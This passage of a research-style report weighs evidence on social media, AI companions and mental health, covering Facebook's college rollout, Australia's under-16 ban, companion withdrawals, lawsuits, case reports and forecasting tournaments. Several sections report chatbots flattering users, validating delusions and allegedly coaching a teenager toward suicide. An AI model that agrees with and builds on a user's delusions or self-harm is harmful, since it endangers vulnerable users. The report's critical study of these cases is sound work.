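There is better evidence on Facebook's early years. Mark Zuckerberg launched the site at Harvard in February 2004 and opened it to other colleges in stages over the next two years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this staggered rollout as a natural experiment. They matched the dates when colleges gained access with more than 430,000 responses from college students to a long-running health survey.

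Like the study of companion users' Reddit posts, this one used difference-in-differences. The economists subtracted the change in mental health at colleges still waiting for Facebook from the change at colleges that had just got it. This cancels out anything that troubled students at both groups alike, such as the Iraq war or the job market. The method works only if mental health at the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. That was not guaranteed, because Facebook went to selective colleges first, but the economists found no sign that the groups had been diverging before it arrived.

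Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations on an index made up mostly of questions about depression and anxiety. The researchers put this at about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The harm was larger among students who had more reason to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. This pattern fits one of critics' oldest complaints about the site, that it encourages such comparisons.

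This is stronger evidence of harm than the surveys or the trend, because students could not choose when their college got Facebook. It also covers nearly everyone at a college at once, including students who never joined, so it comes closer to the global effect than any trial that pays individuals to quit. If Felton's argument is right, the global effect could be several times the local one. Here the effect was almost the same size as the 0.09 SD that individuals gained by leaving Facebook in 2018. The populations and the product differ too much for this comparison to settle the question, but it does not support a much larger global effect.

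If depression means scoring above a fixed point on a bell curve, an effect of this size would account for less than a fifth of the national rise. Shifting every teenager by 0.085 SD would raise the rate from 8.2% in 2011 to about 9.6%, while the actual rate in 2019 was 15.7%. Reaching 15.7% would take a shift of about 0.39 SD, more than four times as large. On this evidence, the forecast of harm was right about direction but, as an explanation of the whole rise, probably wrong about size.

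Its defenders fairly reply that the Facebook of 2004 had no ranked feed or phone app, and that its users were adults. Instagram on a 12-year-old's phone might do far more damage, or it might do less. The college study doesn't show which, because it examined a different product. A forecast about Facebook in 2008 had the same limitation, since the product later changed.

### Australia's limit for under-16s

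Australia adopted the second of Haidt's reforms nationwide. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and a 14-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expected the law to give children more time for beaches, parks and friends, and Haidt expected them to get "countless hours of their childhoods back" (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026, *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*).

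For *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026), Barnes, Hall and colleagues surveyed 408 adolescents just before the law took effect and again about three months later. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Only two-thirds of these users had encountered any age check, and the most common check was being asked their age. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds.

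The study's main test was a *regression discontinuity*, which compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be much alike, except that the law covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in use at the 16th birthday would show the law's effect. The estimated jump in daily use was about 5 percentage points, with a plausible range of −92 to +83, which includes nearly every possible answer. Only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to count. The researchers had designed the study to detect a halving of daily use, so it was likely to miss a smaller effect.

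The test therefore did not justify news reports that the law had "little impact." Daily use rose from 80% to 89% among participants aged 16 and over but fell among the 14- and 15-year-olds. The difference between these changes is 18 percentage points in the direction the law intended. This comparison is rough because it includes only about 100 older teenagers, and use in the two age groups might have changed differently even without the law. But the data are compatible with either a modest effect or no effect.

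The fullest figures come from *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation and reviewed the findings. The evaluation followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from late 2025 to March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share using one, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. Children used social media as often as before, and most reported little or no change in their well-being.

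Half of those who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, calls this the one number worth remembering. The figure also suits the regulator, because its law looks better if the companies are at fault. But the regulator had no reason to invent such a disappointingly small fall in use, and Barnes and colleagues independently found the same weak age checks.

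The regulator had earlier publicised a more favourable figure. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gives a drop in account ownership from 49.7% to 31.3%. That figure probably comes from an earlier survey of parents. If so, it is biased towards showing a larger drop, because parents who don't know about an account will report that it has gone. The later evaluation found that, among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

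*Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, the study protocol, cites a preliminary estimate that account deactivations under the law would affect about 1,194,000 young people. In the three-month survey, about a third of children with accounts, or roughly 18% of all children aged 10 to 15, said they had lost an account. Australia has about two million children of that age, so about 360,000 had been affected by then.

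The newest result looks similar. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in December. By July 2026, 57 of them had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. The teenagers in the study spent about as much time on social media as a different group surveyed in February 2024.

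So far, the Australian forecast has been wrong about the size of the effect. The ban's supporters blame enforcement. "Big tech is failing to obey the laws", the communications minister, Anika Wells, said in March, as quoted in CP24's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026). She may well be right, and heavier fines could change the result. But a forecast of a law's effects also has to account for whether the law will be carried out. Enthusiasts tend to quote only the chance that greatly reduced use will measurably improve well-being. If that chance is 50%, and the chance that a ban will greatly reduce use is 40%, the chance of the promised improvement is 20%.

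Earlier laws have had mixed success with the first of those steps. Geraghty and Goldstein, who want the Australian law to work, were sceptical because Chinese and South Korean limits on screen time had failed. Barnes and colleagues note that British age checks cut visits to pornographic websites by 30% to 50%. The British law required proof of age before entry, whereas many Australian platforms accepted a typed-in birthday.

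The law could still work by changing what children think is normal. The share who agreed that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, although actual use barely moved. If that share keeps falling, staying off may become easier, which is the group effect Haidt's argument depends on. Later surveys, which run to the end of 2027, are needed to show whether use also falls.

Some people also feared that teenagers banned from social media would turn to chatbots. The eSafety Commissioner found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions, while daily use of messaging services rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. More of Barnes and colleagues' participants said they had cut their time with AI companions (23–40%, depending on age) than said they had increased it (8–12%). This is mild evidence against the fear, but most of these teenagers never lost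 social media, so few needed a replacement for it.

### When companies withdraw a companion

AI companions have already undergone sudden changes too. In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, stopped its characters from taking part in erotic role-play. Characters that many users had treated as partners now deflected or refused. In March, after an outcry, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before 1 February.

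Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed Replika users' Reddit posts from around the time of the change and then surveyed users. Many felt that their companion had become somebody else, and those who felt this most strongly mourned more and valued the new version less. In further studies, users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. This is good evidence that users were attached to their companions, but little evidence of whether Replika had been good for them, since someone can grieve for a harmful relationship.

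Nobody had measured users' loneliness, sleep or contact with friends just before the change, so researchers had to rely on the people who posted, who were probably the most upset. Users who didn't mind the change, or who called an old friend instead, went unrecorded. Luka's decision to restore the feature by joining date also created a cutoff that researchers could have used, much like the 16th birthday in Australia. People who joined in the last days of January got erotic role-play back and those who joined in the first days of February did not, though the two groups were presumably similar. Comparing them six months later would have isolated the effect of that one feature, but only Luka had the joining dates.

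Character.AI's limit on teenagers is a larger change. The company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, and it restricted them to two hours a day until then. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost the chats, with 18-year-olds, who kept them. The year-long survey of Character.AI users described earlier can't be used for this comparison because it covered only adults.

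Sample size would be an obstacle, as it was in Australia. By the rule of thumb used for the Bradford trial, detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes about 780 users in two equal groups. Pew found in 2025 that 9% of American teenagers had used Character.AI, so a general survey would have to question about 8,700 young people around the age of 18 to find enough users, many of whom would have tried it only once. Character.AI could have surveyed its own users about their wellbeing in the four weeks before its November deadline.

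National statistics are even less likely to reveal an effect. If a companion product used by 9% of teenagers worsened their depression by 0.2 SD, a bigger effect than most trials of social media have found, the rate of major depressive episodes among those users would rise from 15% to about 20%. The national rate would rise by less than half a percentage point, about as much as the survey moves by chance from one year to the next. Neither a flat nor a rising national trend over the next few years will therefore prove whether companions are harmful.

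OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, creating two events that researchers could study. The first removal came on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It had already reversed an update that April that made GPT-4o flattering. Users protested the removal, many of them because they had lost a companion, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

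Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 social media posts from the August protest. Some users had built their work around the model, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai concluded that taking away users' choice of model helped turn private complaints into a campaign. As with Replika, the posts show who objected and why, but not how other users fared or how the protesters felt by the end of the year.

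The 0.1% would also be hard to study in a survey. A sample of 5,000 ChatGPT users would include about five of them, although across ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users they number hundreds of thousands. Those who lost GPT-4o still had ChatGPT, so the withdrawal tested what happens when a familiar personality disappears, not what happens when people stop confiding in AI.

Italy came closer to a test of that in spring 2023, when its data protection authority's intervention led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Economists including David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to study how much code Italian programmers produced. Output dropped for a couple of days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. The economists did not measure loneliness, and few people would have thought of ChatGPT as company in early 2023.

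All of these events show only what happens when people stop using a product. The experiment on X found that switching a feed off did not undo the effect of switching it on, so people's distress or relief after losing a product is a poor guide to how using it affected them. The college study worked because it observed people as they started using Facebook, and because many colleges were already taking part in a health survey before Facebook reached them.

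Companion makers regularly release features in one country or to one group of subscribers before the rest. If they chose the order at random and published the dates, any national survey that already measures teenagers' loneliness and time with friends could be used to estimate the effects of companions, as the health survey was for Facebook. The only change needed would be a question about which chatbot they use, added before the next release.

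## Case reports and rare severe harm

If a companion seriously harmed one user in a thousand, national statistics would barely move, and many trials would include no one who was seriously harmed. The public therefore learns about severe harm mostly from individual cases, through inquests, lawsuits and doctors' reports.

A single case can show that a kind of harm is possible and suggest how it comes about, but cannot show how often it occurs. It can rarely prove cause, because nobody can observe the same person's life without the technology. The exceptions are outcomes that hardly ever occur otherwise. In 1961, doctors came to suspect thalidomide because babies with severely shortened limbs had been extremely rare before the drug. Depression, psychosis and suicide were common before chatbots and Instagram, so a new case doesn't stand out in the same way.

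### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At her inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while "suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content". He thought that what she saw online had likely contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". His full remarks appear in The Independent's *Molly Russell inquest* (2022).

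The Independent reported that Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and that 2,100 of them (13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes led to binges of such material, some of which Molly had not asked for. Some posts also discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped.

This is much more specific than anything in a survey of screen time, because it covers what one user saw and partly how it reached her. But Walker found only that the material made a "more than minimal" contribution to her death, which leaves open whether she would have lived without it. By his account, she was already depressed when the material affected her. Her depression may have led her to some of the posts, but that doesn't excuse software that kept supplying more.

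Two weeks later, Walker sent a formal warning to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022). He recommended that ministers consider an independent regulator for online content. Coroners write these reports only occasionally, when they think somebody could act to prevent further deaths. The Office for National Statistics analysed 164 such reports about suicides from 2021 and 2022, and England and Wales normally register about 10,000 suicides over two years. The share of the 164 that mention social media would therefore not show how often it plays a part in suicide.

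### The 2026 verdicts on social media

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury reached the first verdict among thousands of similar American lawsuits. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley, said she started using YouTube at six and spent "all day long" on social media as a child. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that ten of the 12 jurors found against Meta and Google's YouTube. The jury awarded $6 million in damages, half of it punitive, and held Meta responsible for 70%.

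American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the court told the jury to disregard the content Kaley had seen. That kind of evidence had mattered most at the Russell inquest. Kaley's lawyers instead attacked the design of the apps, including endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

The companies pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. A juror could believe all of this and still find against them, because the question, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), was whether compulsive use had been a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, not whether the companies had created them. There may have been other substantial factors too. The verdict is one jury's judgment about one woman's childhood, and it can't be used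 to estimate how common such harm is among other children.

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under consumer protection law for misleading the public about safety and failing to protect young users from predators. That verdict concerned a different danger from the one in most forecasts about teenage depression, and average mood scores may miss serious harms of other kinds.

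More than 3,000 personal injury claims and about 1,300 suits by school districts remained in August 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims*, 2026). In June, YouTube settled one of the next test cases, brought by a 15-year-old in Florida (Mion, *Google's YouTube reaches settlement in lawsuit alleging child social media addiction*, 2026). Before the next round of trials, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360, *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). There can be good legal reasons to exclude such evidence, but we could learn less about cause from a verdict reached without it.

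### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she blamed his long and intimate conversations with the app's characters. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the companies were settling her suit and others like it. No jury therefore weighed the evidence, and the settlement, like Meta's, provides little evidence about cause. The lawyer Clay Calvert points out in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) that the main legal questions also remain open.

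Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats, saying this would set a "precedent that prioritizes teen safety" (Fortune (2025)). In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy protection and put itself up for sale, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Dupré (2026), *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Any buyer would presumably get its chat records, which could show how often conversations like Sewell's occurred.

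The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in 2025. His family claims that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. In a separate post, OpenAI acknowledged that replies could break its rules and that its software had sometimes failed to block content because it rated the content as less serious than it was. It said it was strengthening the safeguards so that they would stay reliable in long conversations. The admission is good evidence that the safeguards can fail, but it doesn't show what the failure contributed to any one death.

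A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases, including Raine's, in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The proceedings were still at an early stage in August, when a second judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

Florida then sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states and four private plaintiffs sued on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, so they could win without any court deciding whether ChatGPT caused a death.

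### Delusions in long conversations

Some of the suits concern delusions. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

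Doctors have described less extreme cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who arrived at hospital sleepless and confused, hearing voices and believing she had special powers. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months. The bot had wrongly assured her that someone she liked felt the same way, and its replies about past lives had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a low fever and had had cold symptoms for a week, so her doctors had to look for a physical cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking a substance. A chatbot's replies supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

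The likely mechanism starts when a user brings up an odd idea and the chatbot, which tends to agree with people, supports it. The user returns with a stronger version, and the chatbot builds on that one, where a friend might at some point say that the idea sounds worrying. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that this pattern develops when a vulnerable person meets a flattering chatbot that also invents facts. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes the drift as taking days or weeks, so a test of single replies can miss it.

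The case reports can suggest this mechanism but can't establish it. People becoming psychotic often sleep badly, withdraw from others and talk obsessively about their ideas, and some now do that talking with a chatbot. The conversation might be making the illness worse, or the symptoms might simply be showing up in it.

The best attempt to get beyond single cases is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). It searched the psychiatric notes of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, from December 2022 to April 2026, for mentions of AI. Among patients with a psychotic disorder, it found 28 whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis, or 0.013% of everyone in mental health care there. The chatbot had apparently amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and seemed to have triggered new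 symptoms in three who were previously healthy.

These figures are probably too low, because they include only patients whose clinicians learned of their chatbot use and recorded it. Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o, which OpenAI later admitted had become too flattering. This timing fits the proposed mechanism, but far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to read about "AI psychosis" in the news.

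### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI can look for signs of distress in far more people than a hospital can. On 27 October 2025, it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates the share of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users cited by The Decoder.

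| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI produced these estimates by writing detailed guides to each kind of conversation, asking outside clinicians to review its definitions, and using software to flag matching conversations. It warned that the numbers were initial and might change substantially as its methods improved.

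The main difficulty is false alarms, which OpenAI acknowledges. If only 0.05% of users, or 400,000 people, show signs of suicidal planning in a week, software that catches 80% of them finds 320,000. Wrongly flagging just 0.11% of everyone else adds about 880,000 people, for a total of 1.2 million. The published figure would then be three times the true one, even though the software was right about more than 99.8% of users. OpenAI's post gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how closely this example matches the real figures. The published figure could also be too low, because many people in danger never mention it to a chatbot.

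The categories also overlap. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users* added the three groups and got nearly three million people, which is the highest the total could be. If everyone in the smaller groups also belonged to the largest, the total would be 1.2 million.

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut unsuitable replies in these conversations by 65% to 80%. This estimate measures how often ChatGPT's replies meet OpenAI's own standard, not what happened to the users. Clinicians asked to judge replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The law professor Robin Feldman, quoted in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, credited OpenAI for sharing the numbers but doubted that a person at risk would be able to heed on-screen warnings.

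### Suicides that would happen anyway

The 1.2 million figure invites the conclusion that ChatGPT is driving people to suicide on an enormous scale. To see what it implies, start with the base rate. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users had the same rate, the number of deaths among them would be:

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year

At the average suicide rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have talked to it in their last days, just as others would have searched the web or phoned a friend. For the 1.2 million users in the flagged group, the same calculation gives 108 deaths a year. That is surely far too low, because people who talk about planning suicide are at much higher risk than average. At 20 times the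 average risk, there would be about 2,200 deaths a year.

So a few dozen lawsuits, or even a few thousand, would not show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 1%, there would be 720 extra deaths a year, and most of the families would never see the conversations, let alone sue. If it lowered the risk by 1%, there would be 720 fewer deaths a year, and nobody could name anyone it had saved.

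What would separate them is a comparison of rates:

extra deaths = number of users × (death rate with the chatbot − death rate without it)

Comparing users with non-users is not enough to find the second rate, because people in crisis may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Users could therefore have a higher death rate even if chatbots helped them.

A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but with two equal groups it would need about half a million people followed for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate, and about 37 million to detect a rise of 10%. In the French trial of 12,365 people, the expected number of suicides over four weeks was less than 0.1.

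OpenAI has enough users for such a study, but it lacks their death records. It could instead measure a more common outcome, for example by giving a safer model to a random half of users for a month before releasing it to everyone, then comparing how many in each half later show signs of suicidal planning. But a model that keeps directing people to a helpline might teach them to stop mentioning suicide, so the measured rate would fall while the danger stayed the same. Hospital visits would be a better measure, if health services and companies could link their records without exposing patients.

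### How an average near zero hides severe harm

Suppose that 1,000 people start using a companion. Of these, 990 feel very slightly better, by 0.02 standard deviations, and ten get much worse, by 2 SD. The average change is:

(990 × 0.02 − 10 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = −0.0002 SD

A perfect measurement of the average would show no effect at all. Yet with ten million users, 100,000 people would be seriously worse off.

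The ten would not stand out in a trial either, because some people get much worse in any month, with or without a chatbot. Random assignment solves this if researchers count the people in each group who get much worse. Suppose a trial has 5,000 people in each group, and 100 in the control group and 150 in the companion group get much worse. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the trial would reveal the harm even if the groups' averages were identical. Researchers could report these counts alongside the average with almost no extra work.

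Much of the reassuring research on social media looked only at averages. The tiny link that Orben and Przybylski found between technology use and teenagers' well-being, for example, is compatible with severe harm to a small number of teenagers. The coroner in Molly Russell's case was concerned about what she saw online, but many of the surveys behind this research asked how long teenagers spent there, which could be the same for two girls with very different feeds.

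The average may well have been right, but it was a mistake to conclude from it that nobody was being seriously harmed. This report calls that mistake a "wrong target". The label doesn't imply that severe harm is widespread. The inquest is independent evidence of one death to which social media contributed, and averages near zero are almost no help in estimating how many more there were.

### When vivid cases mislead

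Forecasters who read mainly about cases are likely to make the opposite mistake and overestimate how common severe harm is. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Newspapers report the death of a boy who confided in a chatbot, but they rarely report on users who confide in one and come to no harm.

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that for over a century people with psychosis have included the technology of their day in their delusions. Someone in 1950 who believed the radio was sending them messages had probably not become ill because of the radio. The Vanderbilt records show the same pattern with AI. Besides the 28 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, the researchers found another 28 who had delusions involving AI but no record of chatbot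 use. A forecaster who counted every delusion about AI as harm from a chatbot would have doubled the number of cases.

Radios couldn't reply to their listeners, so the history of older technologies can't rule out a new effect. It does suggest that forecasters should expect many alarming stories even if chatbots make nobody ill, and should pay more attention to how these stories differ from older ones. The most worrying detail in the recent cases is that the chatbot's replies agreed with the delusion and added to it.

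One early warning largely avoided both mistakes. *The Parallel Consultation* recounts that in 2023, before the best-known cases, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people already prone to psychosis. He named a small group and a mechanism, while others were making predictions about a whole generation. The Vanderbilt cases, mostly people with earlier symptoms, fit his description. But he gave no rate, so even if he was right about the direction of the effect, a health service could not tell from his warning whether to expect 28 such patients or 2,800.

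## Forecasting tournaments and a worked forecast for AI companions

Østergaard gave no number, but forecasting tournaments require participants to give probabilities or quantities for fixed dates. The organisers score every answer once the results are known. Hardly any of the famous warnings about social media were tested this way, so tournaments offer a rare measure of how well experts foresee social change.

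### The Brier score

For yes-or-no questions, organisers usually use the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It squares the gap between the probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − result)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.85 to an event that does not happen scores 0.85², or 0.72. If the event does happen, the score is 0.15², or 0.02. An answer of 0.5 always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 would have done better by answering 0.5 to every question.

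Overstating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. Suppose a commentator privately thinks an event is 60% likely. Reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, where lower is better. Reporting certainty gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. The commentator might still report certainty, because editors rarely score forecasts.

Even if a forecaster's 85% predictions come true 85% of the time, about one in seven will have a Brier score of 0.72, and the average will be 0.13. The 2010 canvassing cannot be given a Brier score because its 85% was a share of the panel, not a probability.

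### Social scientists against simple rules

In spring 2020, researchers invited social scientists to forecast 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party and racial bias. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts covering the year from May 2020. Six months in, 120 teams made 546 forecasts for the remaining six months, and the earlier teams could revise theirs.

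Every team received the same monthly data going back to January 2017. The organisers compared the teams with 802 members of the public, who saw the same data, and with three crude statistical methods: the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a *random walk*, which starts from the latest figure and adds random steps. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the crude methods or the public.

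In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures, people's stated views about gender and careers. In the second, they beat all three on five measures. They did worst in the second tournament on polarisation, where their errors were about twice as large as those of a straight line. Their clearest advantage over the public was in forecasting life satisfaction. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting well-being, although the organisers estimated life satisfaction from the words people used on Twitter instead of asking them.

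The pandemic made forecasting harder for everyone. Many of the measures jumped in its first six months and then drifted back, and the forecasts for those early months were the worst. The participants were also volunteers with no cash prizes for accuracy. They might do better in calmer years, but extrapolating a straight line would also be more accurate then.

About half the teams relied on theory or intuition instead of building a model from the data, and in the first tournament these teams did no better than the public. Teams that used past data did better, and simple models beat complicated ones. Grossmann and colleagues also found that teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before. These advantages were small. Tournament experience, one of the most useful, accounted for about 1% of the differences in accuracy.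 Teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

Revising forecasts also helped, apparently because teams had six more months of data. Teams that updated their forecasts after six months improved a great deal, but they were no more accurate than teams that joined at that point.

Grossmann and colleagues suggest several reasons why the forecasts did poorly. Social scientists often study small effects that published research overestimates, and they study individuals, whose behaviour may not add up to that of a society. Both problems affect anyone who takes an effect from a trial of companions and multiplies it by the number of users, as the worked forecast below does. An easy safeguard is to record a "no change" forecast beside the one that predicts a change and check later which was closer.

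### What the LEAP panel predicted about companions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs tournaments and expert panels, began monthly surveys of AI specialists in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, in which the 339 experts were computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. The panel, known as LEAP, also includes 60 *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

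One question was what share of American adults would report using AI for companionship at least once a day. Respondents saw a starting figure of 6%, from a July 2025 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. The median expert forecast 10% for the end of 2027, 15% for 2030 and 30% for 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers, while the median member of the public expected 20% by 2040.

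The experts also had to state how unsure they were. For 2030, the typical expert gave a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 10% and the same chance that it would be above 25%. This forecast can be scored, and it is far better than those the panels of 2010 to 2025 made about relationships. But it covers use, not effects, so an expert who thinks companions will relieve loneliness and one who thinks they will ruin friendships could both answer 30%.

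Even the answer to the question about use depends on the poll. AP-NORC found that 16% of adults had ever used AI for companionship. Seven months later, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 4% used chatbots for companionship, which is lower than AP-NORC's figure for daily use alone. Pew's respondents could also choose "fun or entertainment" and "emotional support or advice", and some people whose chats could count as companionship may have picked those instead, so the lower figure probably doesn't mean that companionship use collapsed.

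LEAP's rules could push the result the other way. A poll qualifies if it asks about daily use for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships", which is broader than what the 6% figure measured. In Pew's survey, adding emotional support to companionship raises the share from 4% to between 10% and 14%, depending on how many people chose both. The forecast could therefore come true partly because a pollster used broader wording. If no suitable poll exists, the institute will survey at least 1,000 adults itself. With a sample of 1,000, a true figure of 15% could easily come out as 13% or 17%.

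The 15% forecast for 2030 looks high compared with other data. About a quarter of American adults used a chatbot daily for any purpose in February 2026. Unless that group grows, three-fifths of it would have to use chatbots for company every day to reach 15%. About half of adults had never used one, and roughly seven in ten of these non-users told Pew Research Center that they were unlikely to start within a year. Young adults could still raise the share. One in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), and they may keep the habit as they age.

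The institute's forecasters have also underestimated AI progress before. In its 2022 tournament, experts gave a 21% probability to the score that AI reached on a test of competition mathematics, and superforecasters gave it 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If we treat these forecasts as answers to a yes-or-no question, their Brier scores are 0.62 and 0.82. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over 38 questions on many subjects, and that both did much better than educated members of the public.

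Forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics, which is a reason to raise forecasts of what companions will be able to do, but not necessarily forecasts of how many people will want one. Demand may depend on how lonely people are, which doesn't affect whether AI can solve competition problems.

### A correction, and a forecast about happiness

In its first results, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality.

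Two experts could both answer 23% to that question while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One might be sure that progress will not be rapid but expect 23% of colleagues to misjudge it as rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel would call it rapid, and be sure that otherwise no one would choose that scenario. Reading their answers as the probability of rapid progress would treat them as agreeing.

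Readers pointed out the problem in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, and the institute, to its credit, corrected both the post and the paper within weeks. Even forecasting specialists made a mistake close to the one people make with the 2010 vote. The mistake does not affect the companion figures, because the 15% was always a share of adults.

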